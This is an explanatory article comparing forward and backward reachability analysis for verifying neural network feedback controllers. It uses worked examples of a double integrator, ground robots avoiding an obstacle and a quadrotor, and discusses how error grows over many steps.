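# Whether backward reachability avoids the error growth of forward reachability in neural network control loops

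## Neural control loops and the two directions of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. It grew out of model checking, the automatic verification of discrete systems such as computer hardware, and researchers extended it to continuous motion in the 1990s, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. Engineers use it to prove that a machine avoids dangerous states. Simulation can reveal that a system is unsafe, but no finite number of safe runs can prove that it is safe, because the starting states between the sampled ones remain unchecked.

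The systems in question here have a neural network as their controller. At each time step the network reads the state of the vehicle (its position and velocity, say) and outputs a control input. The vehicle moves, the network reads the new state, and so on. This arrangement is a neural feedback loop, and the vehicle without its controller is the plant. When the plant is linear, the loop is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c, \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t),$$

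where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the control input, $\pi$ is the network, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $c$ are known. It helps to write $f$ for the whole loop, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. The network itself is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and then (except in the last layer) applies an activation function to every entry. The usual activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

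The standard small test is the double integrator, a point that moves along a line. Its state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and its control is an acceleration that stays constant for one second:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c = 0.$$

The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, with 51 weights and biases in total. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, trained it on 2,420 pairs of state and control. The pairs came from a model predictive controller, which picked each control by optimising over the next ten steps, with the control limited to between −1 and 1. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, ran their backward methods on the same network, so measurements in both directions exist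 for the same loop.

### Forward sets, backward sets and the two safety tests

Forward analysis begins with the initial set $X_0$, the states in which the vehicle might start. The forward reachable set after $t$ steps follows from a recursion:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = X_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \{\, f(x) : x \in \mathcal{R}_t \,\}.$$

In words: push every state of the current set through the loop once and collect the results.

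Backward analysis begins at the other end, with a target set $X_T$. For a safety proof the target set is the thing to avoid, such as an obstacle. The backprojection set $\mathcal{P}_{-t}$ contains every state from which the loop, under its own network, is in the target set exactly $t$ steps later:

$$\mathcal{P}_0 = X_T, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{-(t+1)} = \{\, x : A x + B\pi(x) + c \in \mathcal{P}_{-t} \,\}.$$

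A third set leaves the network out. Let $U$ be the set of admissible controls (a motor has a maximum torque) and $X$ the operating region, meaning the states that the vehicle could plausibly be in. The one-step backreachable set is

$$\mathcal{Q}_{-1} = \{\, x \in X : A x + B u + c \in X_T \ \text{for some } u \in U \,\},$$

the states from which some admissible control, not necessarily the network's, leads to the target. The network's own choice is one of the admissible controls, so $\mathcal{Q}_{-1}$ contains $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$, provided that $X$ leaves out no state the vehicle could have come from. It usually contains a great deal else.

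The terms vary between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the backprojection set. It also allows for disturbances such as wind, so it distinguishes the set of states that *may* reach the target under some disturbance from the set that *must* reach it under all of them. Proving that a vehicle avoids an obstacle requires the "may" set.

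Each direction gives a safety test over a horizon of $N$ steps. The forward test passes if no forward set meets the unsafe set, that is, if $\mathcal{R}_t \cap X_T = \emptyset$ for every $t$ from 0 to $N$. The backward test passes if no backprojection set meets the initial set, that is, if $\mathcal{P}_{-t} \cap X_0 = \emptyset$ for the same values of $t$.

With exact sets, the two tests always agree. Suppose that some starting state $x_0$ reaches the unsafe set after $t$ steps. Its end point lies in both $\mathcal{R}_t$ and $X_T$, so the forward test fails. The state $x_0$ lies in both $X_0$ and $\mathcal{P}_{-t}$, so the backward test fails at the same $t$. Conversely, if either test fails, such a state exists. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, stated the equivalence for a very general class of systems and noted that it carries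 over to discrete ones. The result covers systems with no free input and systems with worst-case input. It does not extend to the question of whether some safe input exists, for which Mitchell showed that forward sets can give the wrong answer. The result applies to a neural feedback loop because the network fixes the control at every state.

So if one direction certifies a loop and the other does not, the reason has to be approximation.

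Computing the exact sets of a neural feedback loop is intractable in practice, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one. If the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the true set, and the safety proof holds. If they do intersect, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too loose. The excess of the over-approximation over the true set is called its conservatism, and too much of it makes a safe loop impossible to certify. The backward method of Everett and colleagues instead produces under-approximations, which lie inside the true set. These can prove that a robot reaches its goal, but they cannot prove that it avoids obstacles, because they may leave out states that lead to a collision.

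### Why a network does not run backwards

For a plant without a network, computing backward in time is little more than a change of variables. If $A$ is invertible and the control is known, the previous state is $A^{-1}(x_{t+1} - Bu_t - c)$. In a neural feedback loop, the control is $\pi(x_t)$, which depends on the unknown previous state $x_t$.

Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues both give two reasons why working backward through the network layer by layer fails. First, a ReLU sends every number at or below zero to zero, so an output of zero could have come from any of those numbers, and the backward sets become unbounded almost immediately. Second, the weight matrices may be singular or not square, in which case they cannot be inverted. In the double integrator's network, the last layer turns five numbers into one, so a four-dimensional family of inputs to that layer yields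 the same control. Some researchers have designed networks that are invertible by construction, but a method that required them could not check the networks most people train.

Describing all the states in $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$ is hard, but checking whether a given state belongs to it only requires running the loop forward once. The usual workaround takes advantage of this by using only forward tools.

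### One backward step

The procedure of Rober and colleagues for a linear plant has three stages.

1. Ignore the network. Among all pairs $(x, u)$ with $x \in X$, $u \in U$ and $Ax + Bu + c \in X_T$, find the smallest and the largest value of each state variable. Each search is a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The answers form a box around the backreachable set.
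2. Relax the network over that box. An algorithm called CROWN computes two affine functions that bracket the network's output, $\Phi x + \beta \le \pi(x) \le \Psi x + \alpha$, for every $x$ in the box. This pair of bounds is the relaxation, and the box is its relaxation domain. The larger the domain, the looser the bounds, because two flat surfaces have to enclose more of a bent one.
3. Solve two linear programs per state variable again, this time keeping $x$ inside the box and $u$ between the two affine bounds. The result is a smaller box that contains $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$.

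The computed set contains every dangerous state. If $x$ is in $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$, then the pair $(x, \pi(x))$ satisfies the constraints of stage 1, so $x$ is in the first box. The affine bounds hold inside that box, so the pair also satisfies the constraints of stage 3.

The double integrator shows how much larger the box of stage 1 can be than the target. In this example, the target is the one from Everett and colleagues' own backward demonstration, with positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. The control $u$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, with no further limit on the state. A target state with position $p'$ and velocity $v'$ then has the previous state $v = v' - u$ and $p = p' - v' + u/2$. The box of stage 1 therefore runs from 1.75 to 3.75 in position and from −1.25 to 1.25 in velocity. Its area is 5, compared with 0.25 for the target.

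For the later stages, we replace the network with a rule simple enough to compute by hand, $u = -v/2$, which brakes in proportion to speed. If the relaxation keeps the control within 0.1 of this rule, stage 3 gives positions from 2.025 to 3.475 and velocities from −0.7 to 0.7, an area of 2.03. The true backprojection set is a slanted parallelogram of area 0.5. Enclosing it in the tightest upright box raises the area to 1.25, and the slack in the relaxation raises it further to 2.03. Rober and colleagues identify the same two sources of error for linear plants.

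Nonlinear plants need more complex methods, so Rober and colleagues enclose the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds and solve mixed-integer programs, in which some variables take only whole values. These variables can encode a ReLU network exactly, which removes the relaxation error, but bounding the dynamics introduces a different error. Akinwande and colleagues also do without the control limits of stage 1. They start from the whole operating region and shrink it in repeated passes, a technique called domain refinement.

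### One forward step with the same relaxation

The forward step of Everett and colleagues needs no stage 1, because the current set is already known. The network is relaxed over the box $X_t$ that contains the current states. To bound a state variable from above at the next step, the method uses the network's upper bound wherever the matching entry of $B$ is positive and its lower bound wherever that entry is negative. Substituting these bounds into the dynamics gives an affine function of $x_t$, and its maximum over $X_t$ is the upper bound. The lower bound is found the same way, with the network bounds swapped and a minimum in place of the maximum. Because $X_t$ is a box, the maximum can be computed without a linear program, by adding to the value at the centre the sum of each half-width times the absolute value of its coefficient. On the double integrator, this formula ran more than ten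 times as fast as the solver and returned the same sets.

The error grows more slowly when the bounds are functions of the state. A cruder method takes the network's extreme outputs over the whole box and applies either extreme at every state. This method is sound, but it lets the vehicle brake hard in states where the network would never brake, and Everett and colleagues found that the error then builds up far faster.

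With the hand-made braking rule, the same slack of 0.1 and the same small rectangle as the starting set, one forward step gives positions from 2.26 to 3.24 and velocities from −0.225 to 0.225. This enclosure has area 0.44, about three and a half times the true set's area of 0.125, compared with about four times for the backward enclosure. Using equal slack favors the backward step in this comparison, because its relaxation has to hold over a box of area 5 and the forward relaxation only over one of area 0.25. With a real network, the backward bounds would therefore normally be looser.

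### How the error builds up over many steps

A proof needs more than one step, and each step starts from the previous enclosure, which is already a little too large, so the error grows. The wrapping effect is the part of this growth that comes from the enclosure's shape. For example, if a loop rotates an upright square set by 45 degrees at each step, and each result is enclosed in a new upright square, the enclosure's area doubles every step. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure has 256 times its area. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) says this error accumulates quickly, and that the effect is more pronounced when the loop contains a network. On the double integrator, Everett and colleagues found that every forward algorithm they compared became looser as the number of steps increased.

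*OVERT* (Sidrane et al., 2021) gave the two ways of chaining steps together the names that later papers use. Concrete analysis encloses the set in a simple shape after every step (an interval such as $1.56 \le x \le 4.67$, in the paper's example) and uses that shape as the initial set for the next step. Each step takes little computation, but the overestimation compounds. In the rotation example, this method produces a final set 256 times too large. Symbolic analysis writes the constraints of several steps into one optimisation problem, with the intermediate states as unknowns, and draws a box only around the final set. Applied to all eight rotations at once, it returns the original square exactly. It requires more computation, because every extra step adds about as many constraints as the one before. Hybrid methods compromise by taking an occasional symbolic step among the concrete ones.

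Backward analysis, like forward analysis, can be concrete or symbolic. A concrete backward analysis uses the latest backprojection box as the target set for the next step. A symbolic one requires the whole sequence $x_{-t}, x_{-t+1}, \dots, x_0$ to obey the loop's constraints and end in the original target. Even in a symbolic analysis, if the network is represented by affine bounds, each step still carries the slack of its own relaxation.

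### The question and three answers

There are three views on whether backward analysis avoids the error growth of forward analysis. Rober and colleagues argue that it does, citing cases where some starting states pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other. A single convex forward set has to cover the gap between them, including the obstacle, while the backprojection sets of an obstacle that the controller steers away from can stay small. The opposing view is that backward error grows as much or more. It rests on Mitchell's sensitivity analysis, in which trajectories that converge in forward time diverge in reverse. The third view is that direction matters less than how a method carries its sets from step to step. This fits the observation by Akinwande and colleagues that concrete backward analysis becomes too conservative in much the same way as concrete forward analysis.

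## The case that backward analysis avoids the growth

In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) argued for starting from the obstacle instead of the vehicle. Later that year, Rober and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear plants and to a six-dimensional quadrotor. Both papers focus on collision avoidance and present a safe robot that backward analysis certifies and forward analysis does not.

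Two arguments support the view that backward analysis avoids the growth. A convex forward set has to cover the gap, and the controller steers away from the obstacle. The strongest version of the view adds that the backward computation may start from a smaller set, since it starts from the unsafe set rather than the initial set. The experiments support some of these three arguments much more than others.

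### Small targets

Suppose a warehouse robot may start anywhere on the floor and must avoid one pillar. Forward analysis has to relax the network over the whole floor at the first step, while backward analysis starts from the pillar. The backward sets do not depend on where the robot starts, so an engineer can compute them once and check any starting position against them. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking the vehicle's current state against the backward sets.

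In the same paper, Rober and colleagues explain why a small target helps. They split the target into pieces and analyse each one separately. A smaller piece has a smaller backreachable set, so the network's relaxation is tighter at the first step. The resulting enclosure is also smaller, which keeps the relaxations tight at later steps. Combining this with splitting the backreachable sets reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computing time.

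This benefit is limited, however. Take a robot whose position changes by exactly its control input at each step, with each component of the control between −1 and 1. If the target is a square of half-width $h$, the previous position can lie up to 1 further out in each direction, so the backreachable box has half-width $h + 1$ and area $4(h+1)^2$. The area is 16 for $h = 1$ and 4.84 for $h = 0.1$. The control limits account for 4 of that 4.84, since even a single-point target gives an area of 4. Reducing the target's area by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the area of the first relaxation domain by a factor of only about 3.3.

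The main experiments do not test this argument. Their targets are larger than their initial sets, so a small target does not explain why backward analysis succeeded. In the ground-robot experiment described below, the obstacle has area 4 and the initial box has area 1. For the quadrotor, the target box has about 32 million times the volume of the initial box, mostly because the initial velocities lie within very narrow ranges.

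### Trajectories that pass an obstacle on both sides

The ground robot is a point in the plane with position $(p_x, p_y)$. Its control input is a velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, which it holds for one second, so that

$$p_{x,t+1} = p_{x,t} + v_{x,t}, \qquad p_{y,t+1} = p_{y,t} + v_{y,t}.$$

The obstacle is a square of half-width 1 at the origin. To obtain a controller that avoids it, Rober and colleagues wrote down a vector field, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position:

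$$v_x = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(1 + \frac{2p_x}{p_x^2 + p_y^2}\right), \qquad v_y = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_y}{p_x^2 + p_y^2} + 2\,\mathrm{sign}(p_y)\,\frac{e^{z}}{(1+e^{z})^2}\right),$$

with $z = -p_x/2 - 2$. The clip function limits each component to between −1 and 1.

Far from the obstacle the robot drives to the right at about one unit per second. As it approaches from the left it slows down, and on the horizontal axis it would stop at $p_x = -2$. The vertical component always points away from the axis, upwards above it and downwards below it. The second term of $v_y$ supplies most of this push on the approach and peaks at 0.5 where $p_x = -4$. (The earlier paper prints $+2$ instead of $-2$ in the exponent, which would move the peak to the far side of the obstacle.)

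The network that imitates this field has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. It was trained with 20 passes through 100,000 pairs of position and velocity, sampled uniformly from a square of half-width 10.

In the control case, the initial set is a box of half-width 0.5 centred at (−5, 1). Every starting position is above the axis, so every trajectory passes over the obstacle. The trajectories stay close together, so the forward boxes fit them tightly and forward analysis certifies the robot. The analysis used Reach-LP, a 2021 forward method by Everett and colleagues.

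The test case moves the same box down by one unit, to (−5, 0), so some starting positions lie above the axis and some below. The forward boxes have to contain both groups of trajectories, so they widen quickly and overlap the obstacle. After 0.5 seconds of computation, forward analysis returns no certificate.

Tighter bounds could not have kept a single convex set clear of the obstacle, which can be checked by following the vector field by hand. A robot that starts at (−5, 0.1) is at about (−0.8, 4.1) after seven steps. The field is symmetric about the axis, so one that starts at (−5, −0.1) is then at about (−0.8, −4.1). Any convex set that contains both of these later positions also contains the line between them, which runs through the obstacle. The set would therefore still cross the obstacle if the network's relaxation were exact and no error had built up over the seven steps.

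The true forward set does avoid the obstacle. It is connected, because the network is continuous and the initial box is connected, so some positions must join the upper group to the lower one. These belong to robots that start on or very near the axis, which slow down under the vector field as they approach $p_x = -2$. The set therefore bends around the left side of the obstacle like a horseshoe, and its convex hull covers the obstacle.

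Backward analysis does not have to describe the horseshoe. Rober and colleagues ran it on the same network with the same initial box. Their method divided each backreachable box into 12 pieces and relaxed the network over each piece separately. It chose the cuts by guided partitioning, which simulates random states from the box to estimate where the true backprojection set lies, then concentrates the cuts on the regions furthest from that estimate. The enclosures stayed close to the obstacle and did not reach the initial box, which certified the robot as safe. The computation took 2.0 seconds, four times as long as the forward run.

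The earlier paper reports nearly the same result with a cruder uniform grid of 16 pieces. In it, Rober and colleagues checked nine steps in each direction, which took 0.5 seconds forward and 2.35 seconds backward.

This is good evidence that the choice of direction can decide whether a proof succeeds, but weaker evidence about error growth. The forward method failed because it had only one convex set per step to describe a horseshoe, which is a separate problem from the slack that accumulates from step to step. Rober and colleagues knew of no forward method at the time that could exclude the space between the two groups. They considered splitting the initial box, but expected this to work only if a cut followed the network's dividing line perfectly. *BReach-LP* (Rober, 2023), a thesis that collects the backward methods, describes forward techniques as potentially "prohibitively conservative"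 in nonconvex settings such as obstacle avoidance. In the control case, where all the robots pass on one side, there is no such reason to prefer the backward direction.

### A controller that leaves the obstacle few predecessors

The last argument is that if a controller always steers away from an obstacle, few or no states lead into it, so the true backprojection sets are small or empty. Rober and colleagues point out that in the ideal case, the first backprojection set is empty and the analysis can stop there. A forward analysis has to compute its sets for the full horizon, even when the vehicle is far from danger.

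The ground robot's vector field comes very close to this ideal, because under the field itself essentially no starting position puts the robot inside the obstacle one step later. A robot that starts above or below the obstacle moves further from the axis, and one that starts to the right of it moves right. A robot that starts to the left moves too slowly horizontally to cross the obstacle's left edge within one step, except at heights where it passes above or below the obstacle. A robot that starts inside the obstacle leaves it within one step, unless it starts at the origin, where the formula divides by zero.

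The trained network only approximates the field, and the approximation is hardest near the axis, where the field's vertical velocity jumps from negative to positive but a continuous network has to pass through the values in between. The computed sets also include relaxation error. Because of these two errors, the sets are not empty, but they start small.

Small sets can still grow if the analysis continues for long enough. The more powerful part of the argument is a stopping rule, which Rober and colleagues proved in an appendix. Write $\bar{\mathcal{P}}_{-1}$ for the computed over-approximation of the first backprojection set, and suppose that it lies inside the target:

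$$\bar{\mathcal{P}}_{-1} \subseteq X_T.$$

The true set $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$ lies inside $\bar{\mathcal{P}}_{-1}$, so it also lies inside $X_T$. Now take any state in $\mathcal{P}_{-2}$. One step later the vehicle is in $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$, and therefore in $X_T$. But a state from which the vehicle is in $X_T$ one step later belongs to $\mathcal{P}_{-1}$ by definition. Hence $\mathcal{P}_{-2} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{-1}$, and repeating the argument gives

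$$\cdots \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{-3} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{-2} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{-1} \subseteq X_T.$$

Every backprojection set lies inside the obstacle, however far back it goes. A vehicle that is outside the obstacle at one step stays outside it at every later step.

The proof concerns the true sets. Rober and colleagues add that the later over-approximations should also fall inside the target, but the certificate does not depend on this. The target encloses every later true set, so the analysis can stop without computing more sets or accumulating more error. The certificate holds for any horizon and for every initial set outside the obstacle.

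The appendix also contains a more general lemma, which states that if the enclosure at some step lies inside a set nearer to the target, the union of the sets between them contains everything further back. An analysis that does not meet the condition at its first step may therefore still meet it later.

Forward analysis has a corresponding rule. If every state in the initial set leads back into that set after one step, the vehicle can never leave it. This helps with a loop that settles at a resting point, but not with the ground robot, which drives past the obstacle and never returns to where it started.

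### The stopping rule in practice

In *DRIP*, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) applied the rule to the ground robot, with the same network and obstacle. Their method repeatedly relaxes the loop over its latest enclosure, which shrinks with each pass. The enclosures have slanted faces, whereas the earlier work used boxes. They cut the obstacle into four cells and refined each cell's one-step enclosure 15 times. The convex hull of the four results lay inside the obstacle, so one backward step was enough to certify the robot from every starting point outside the obstacle, including the initial box on which forward analysis failed.

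In the same paper, Everett and colleagues say that conservativeness does compound when a backward analysis runs over several steps, because of the wrapping effect. Their strong result for the backward direction relies on the stopping rule, which made the later steps unnecessary, rather than on a claim that backward error stays small.

The quadrotor experiment applies the rule in a larger state space. The linearised model has a double integrator for each direction in space, so its state consists of three positions and three velocities, and its controls are three accelerations. The obstacle is a cube of half-width 1 centred 2.5 units above the origin. Rober and colleagues again trained a network, this time with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, on a hand-written vector field. The field commands accelerations of magnitude 4 in every direction close to the obstacle and steers only sideways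 further away. The quadrotor starts from a set five units in front of the obstacle, flying towards the obstacle at a speed of about 0.97.

The analysis had a horizon of six steps, but it could stop after one because the first over-approximation lay inside the target. That step still took a lot of computation, because the network's relaxation has to be tight in six dimensions. The earlier uniform scheme cuts every dimension into equal parts, and it needed at least five parts per dimension to verify safety, or $5^6 = 15{,}625$ pieces. With two linear programs per state variable for each piece, one step requires 187,500 programs. Guided partitioning needed only 750 pieces, or at most 9,000 programs.

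| Configuration | Running time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| Uniform grid, with linear programs set up once and reused | 2,064 s |
| The same, skipping programs that cannot change the result | 1,365 s |
| Guided partitioning, with both improvements | 28 s |

The last change alone made the analysis almost 50 times as fast. All four configurations compute backward, so the experiment compares only ways of tightening one backward step.

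The certificate also rules out only slower passes through the obstacle, because the target box includes only velocities between −1 and 1 in each direction. A quadrotor that flies through the obstacle at a sideways speed of 1.5 is never in the target set. Ruling out such a pass would require a larger target.

### A nonlinear robot with a flaw in its controller

The second ground robot moves in the same plane and has the same intended behaviour, but its control inputs are a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$:

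$$p_{x,t+1} = p_{x,t} + v_t \cos\theta_t, \qquad p_{y,t+1} = p_{y,t} + v_t \sin\theta_t.$$

Rober and colleagues converted the vector field into speeds and headings. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons on about a million samples, with more samples near the obstacle. They computed nine backward steps, restarting from a box after each one. None of the boxes met the initial set, which certified the robot as safe. They expected forward analysis to behave as it had for the linear robot, but they did not report a forward run.

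Unlike those of the linear robot, though, the backprojection sets moved steadily to the right, away from both the obstacle and the initial set. This implies that robots to the right of the obstacle drive left into it, which the vector field never directs them to do.

The cause was that the designers measured the heading from 0 to $2\pi$, where both ends of the range mean "straight to the right". To the right of the obstacle, a robot just above the axis should have a heading slightly above 0, and a robot just below it a heading slightly under $2\pi$. These directions are almost identical, but the numbers are far apart. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output has to pass through every value between them as the position changes, including $\pi$, which means "straight to the left". In a thin strip along the axis, the robot therefore turns around and drives into the obstacle. Simulating samples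 from the first backprojection set confirmed that they reach the obstacle in one step.

The sets moved because the danger was real, so the method succeeded by finding it. A forward analysis from the left-hand initial set checks only the states that robots starting there can reach. If its sets were tight enough, it could have certified those robots without revealing anything about the strip on the other side.

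The result weakens the argument that backprojection sets stay small. The controller was meant to avoid the obstacle and did so from the initial set, yet its backprojection sets kept moving for all nine steps. The stopping rule could not apply, however tight the bounds, because some states outside the obstacle really do lead into it. The certificate therefore covers only nine steps. The angle convention was arbitrary, but Rober and colleagues add that if they had measured the heading from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the flaw would have appeared on the left of the obstacle. The sets would then have moved left into the initial set, and the system would have been unsafe.

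Error also grew in this setting. For another target, chosen arbitrarily, Rober and colleagues compared their boxes with simulated samples of the true backprojection sets. The boxes became looser with time, partly because error accumulated and partly because the true sets became less rectangular. Replacing some of the single steps with a symbolic one tightened the boxes. The same group had also measured growing backward error on the double integrator. Akinwande and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier backward approaches for nonlinear plants tend to scale poorly.

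### Which arguments need a good controller

Rober and colleagues also tested a deliberately bad controller by retraining the linear ground robot's network to steer towards the obstacle from positions along the line $p_y = -p_x$. The robot collided after six steps. The fifth and sixth backprojection boxes intersected the initial set, so the method correctly issued no certificate. The longer paper repeats the test with another faulty controller, and the enclosures again spread out from the obstacle until they included the initial set.

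Both the argument from predecessors and the stopping rule therefore depend entirely on the controller. The rule applies only if no state outside the obstacle leads into it within one step. This requirement is stronger than safety from the initial set, because a single state that leads into the obstacle violates it even if the vehicle never reaches that state. The nonlinear robot, for example, was safe from its initial set over nine steps but failed the requirement.

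The small-target argument depends more on the controller after the first backreachable box, which is the same whatever the network does. If a controller brings a vehicle to rest inside a small unsafe region, states from a wide area around the region lead into it, and the backprojection sets grow to cover them all.

A single convex forward set fails whenever the trajectories surround the obstacle, which can happen even with a safe controller, as it did with the ground robot. Backward analysis can succeed in such cases only if its own sets fit into convex shapes that don't cover the initial set. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that the method of Rober and colleagues keeps one box per time step, which can be conservative, and that the true sets are often nonconvex and in several pieces. If the dangerous states lie on both sides of a safe initial set, a single backward box has to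 cover the initial set too, so backward analysis fails for the same reason that forward analysis failed on the ground robot.

These experiments all date from 2022, and Rober, the approach's leading author, has since used both directions. Rober's thesis proposal, *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), verifies a nonlinear six-dimensional quadrotor with forward sets, refining them only where the safety constraints require it. The proposal keeps backward analysis for the problem on which that method first succeeded, nonconvex constraints such as an obstacle in the middle of the vehicle's path.

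## The case that backward error grows too, and faster in stabilised loops

Most controllers are designed to bring a machine to a resting point or onto a planned path. A loop with such a controller usually contracts: nearby trajectories draw closer together as time runs forward, and a small error in the starting state soon fades. The same trajectories spread apart when run backward, and any error in locating them grows. Mitchell used this observation to argue against backward analysis in 2007, fifteen years before Rober and colleagues published their methods for neural feedback loops.

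### How time reversal turns contraction into expansion

Mitchell's analysis follows a single trajectory. Let $\varphi(t, x_0)$ be the state at time $t$ of a system $\dot{x} = f(x)$ that starts at $x_0$. If the starting state moves by a small amount $\delta x$, the later state moves by roughly

$$\varphi(t, x_0 + \delta x) - \varphi(t, x_0) \approx S(t)\,\delta x, \qquad S(t) = \frac{\partial \varphi(t, x_0)}{\partial x_0}.$$

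The sensitivity matrix $S(t)$ starts as the identity and obeys $\dot{S} = F S$, where $F = \partial f / \partial x$ is the Jacobian of the dynamics along the trajectory. To first order, an initial error of size $\|\delta x\|$ has size at most $\|S(t)\|\,\|\delta x\|$ after time $t$.

If $F$ is constant, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $F$ multiplies an error along its eigenvector by $e^{\lambda t}$. The error grows if the real part of $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Mitchell therefore treats large positive real parts as the warning sign. Along an actual trajectory, $F$ changes from moment to moment, so its eigenvalues can indicate error growth but can't prove it.

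A backward analysis starts from the target set and follows the reversed system, $\dot{x} = -f(x)$. The reversed system's Jacobian is $-F$, with eigenvalues $-\lambda$, so errors that shrink like $e^{-3t}$ in the forward analysis grow like $e^{3t}$ in the backward one.

For a neural feedback loop, the forward sensitivity over $t$ steps is a product of one-step Jacobians, and the backward sensitivity is the inverse of that product, if the inverse exists. Mitchell treats sudden jumps in the state the same way, since the inverse of a jump that shrinks errors magnifies them.

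The argument also covers the other sources of error listed in Mitchell's conference slides, such as simplifying the dynamics and replacing the true set with a larger one of a convenient shape. In a neural feedback loop, relaxing the network and drawing a box around the set after each step introduce errors of these kinds.

So far the argument is symmetrical, since a system that expands in forward time would cause problems for forward analysis but not for backward analysis. The case against the backward direction also depends on a claim about which systems people model. Engineers rarely write deterministic models of systems with large forward sensitivity, because such models are useless for prediction (Mitchell makes an exception for chaotic systems). They routinely model strongly contracting systems, because those behave well in simulation. Backward sets are therefore more likely than forward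 sets to be ill-conditioned, meaning that small computational errors cause large errors in the result.

Whether this applies to a neural feedback loop depends on whether the loop contracts, and an obstacle-avoidance loop may not. The ground robot's vector field stretches the gap between two robots on either side of the axis roughly 41-fold in seven steps, so Mitchell's analysis predicts error growth in the forward sets. The clearest success of backward analysis thus came from a loop that spreads its trajectories apart, whereas a controller that parks a car or holds a drone in place draws them together.

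### The toggle circuit

Mitchell's own example is a toggle, an electronic circuit whose output signal has twice the period of its input. Engineers chain toggles to build counters. An earlier forward analysis had shown that, for a suitable class of input signals, the output has the right period and belongs to the same class, so it can drive the next toggle.

Mitchell computed the eigenvalues of the circuit's Jacobian along a simulated trajectory. Even after scaling by $10^{-8}$ to allow for the circuit's short time intervals, the most negative real parts were around −1,000 or lower. In forward time, this contraction quickly makes over-approximation errors negligible. In backward time, errors could grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$ (about $10^{434}$) or more over an interval as short as the simulated one, enough to destroy every correct digit in an ordinary computer calculation.

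The figure is a prediction from the eigenvalues, as Mitchell did not run a backward analysis of the circuit. It is also far from what a vehicle would produce. A loop that halves its errors at every step magnifies them by $2^5 = 32$ over five backward steps, which a verifier might well tolerate. The circuit shows that a system can be easy to analyse forward and hopeless to analyse backward, but it gives little indication of how often that happens with cars and drones.

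### Why a forward algorithm does not help

The backward method of Rober and colleagues uses only forward tools, which might seem to avoid the problem.

Backward reachability does not avoid error growth, because the backward set itself is ill-conditioned, whichever algorithm computes it. Suppose a loop halves its state at every step and the edge of an obstacle lies at 1. The edge of the five-step backward set then lies at 32. If the obstacle's edge moves by 0.01, the edge of the backward set moves by 0.32, and every correct algorithm has to reproduce that movement. Mitchell makes the same point by reversing the dynamics. A backward algorithm applied to the reversed system computes an ordinary forward set, because the two reversals cancel, while a forward algorithm applied to it computes a backward set, with all of its sensitivity.

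### Absolute and relative error in a scalar loop

An invented loop with a single state variable shows how much depends on the way of measuring the error:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1.$$

The actual loop has $w_t = 0$, but the verifier cannot rule out other values because its relaxation of the controller has a slack of 0.1. Both analyses start from an interval of radius 1 and run for five steps.

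The forward enclosure has radius $r_{t+1} = 0.5\,r_t + 0.1$ after each step. A backward step computes $x_t = 2(x_{t+1} - w_t)$, which doubles the radius and adds 0.2.

| Steps | Forward enclosure | Forward exact | Backward enclosure | Backward exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 19.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.031 | 38.2 | 32 |

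After five steps, the absolute error (the enclosure's radius minus the exact radius) is 0.19 forward and 6.2 backward, so the backward analysis is 32 times worse by this measure. The relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the exact radius, has the same two values in reverse, 6.2 forward and 0.19 backward.

This is not a coincidence. After $n$ steps the forward error is

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.5 + \cdots + 0.5^{\,n-1}),$$

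which never exceeds 0.2. The exact forward set meanwhile halves at every step, so a bounded error becomes enormous next to a vanishing set. The backward error is $0.1\,(2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^n)$, which is exactly $2^n$ times the forward error. But the exact backward set has also grown by $2^n$, and dividing one by the other gives back the forward figure. Backward relative error therefore never exceeds 0.2, however long the analysis runs.

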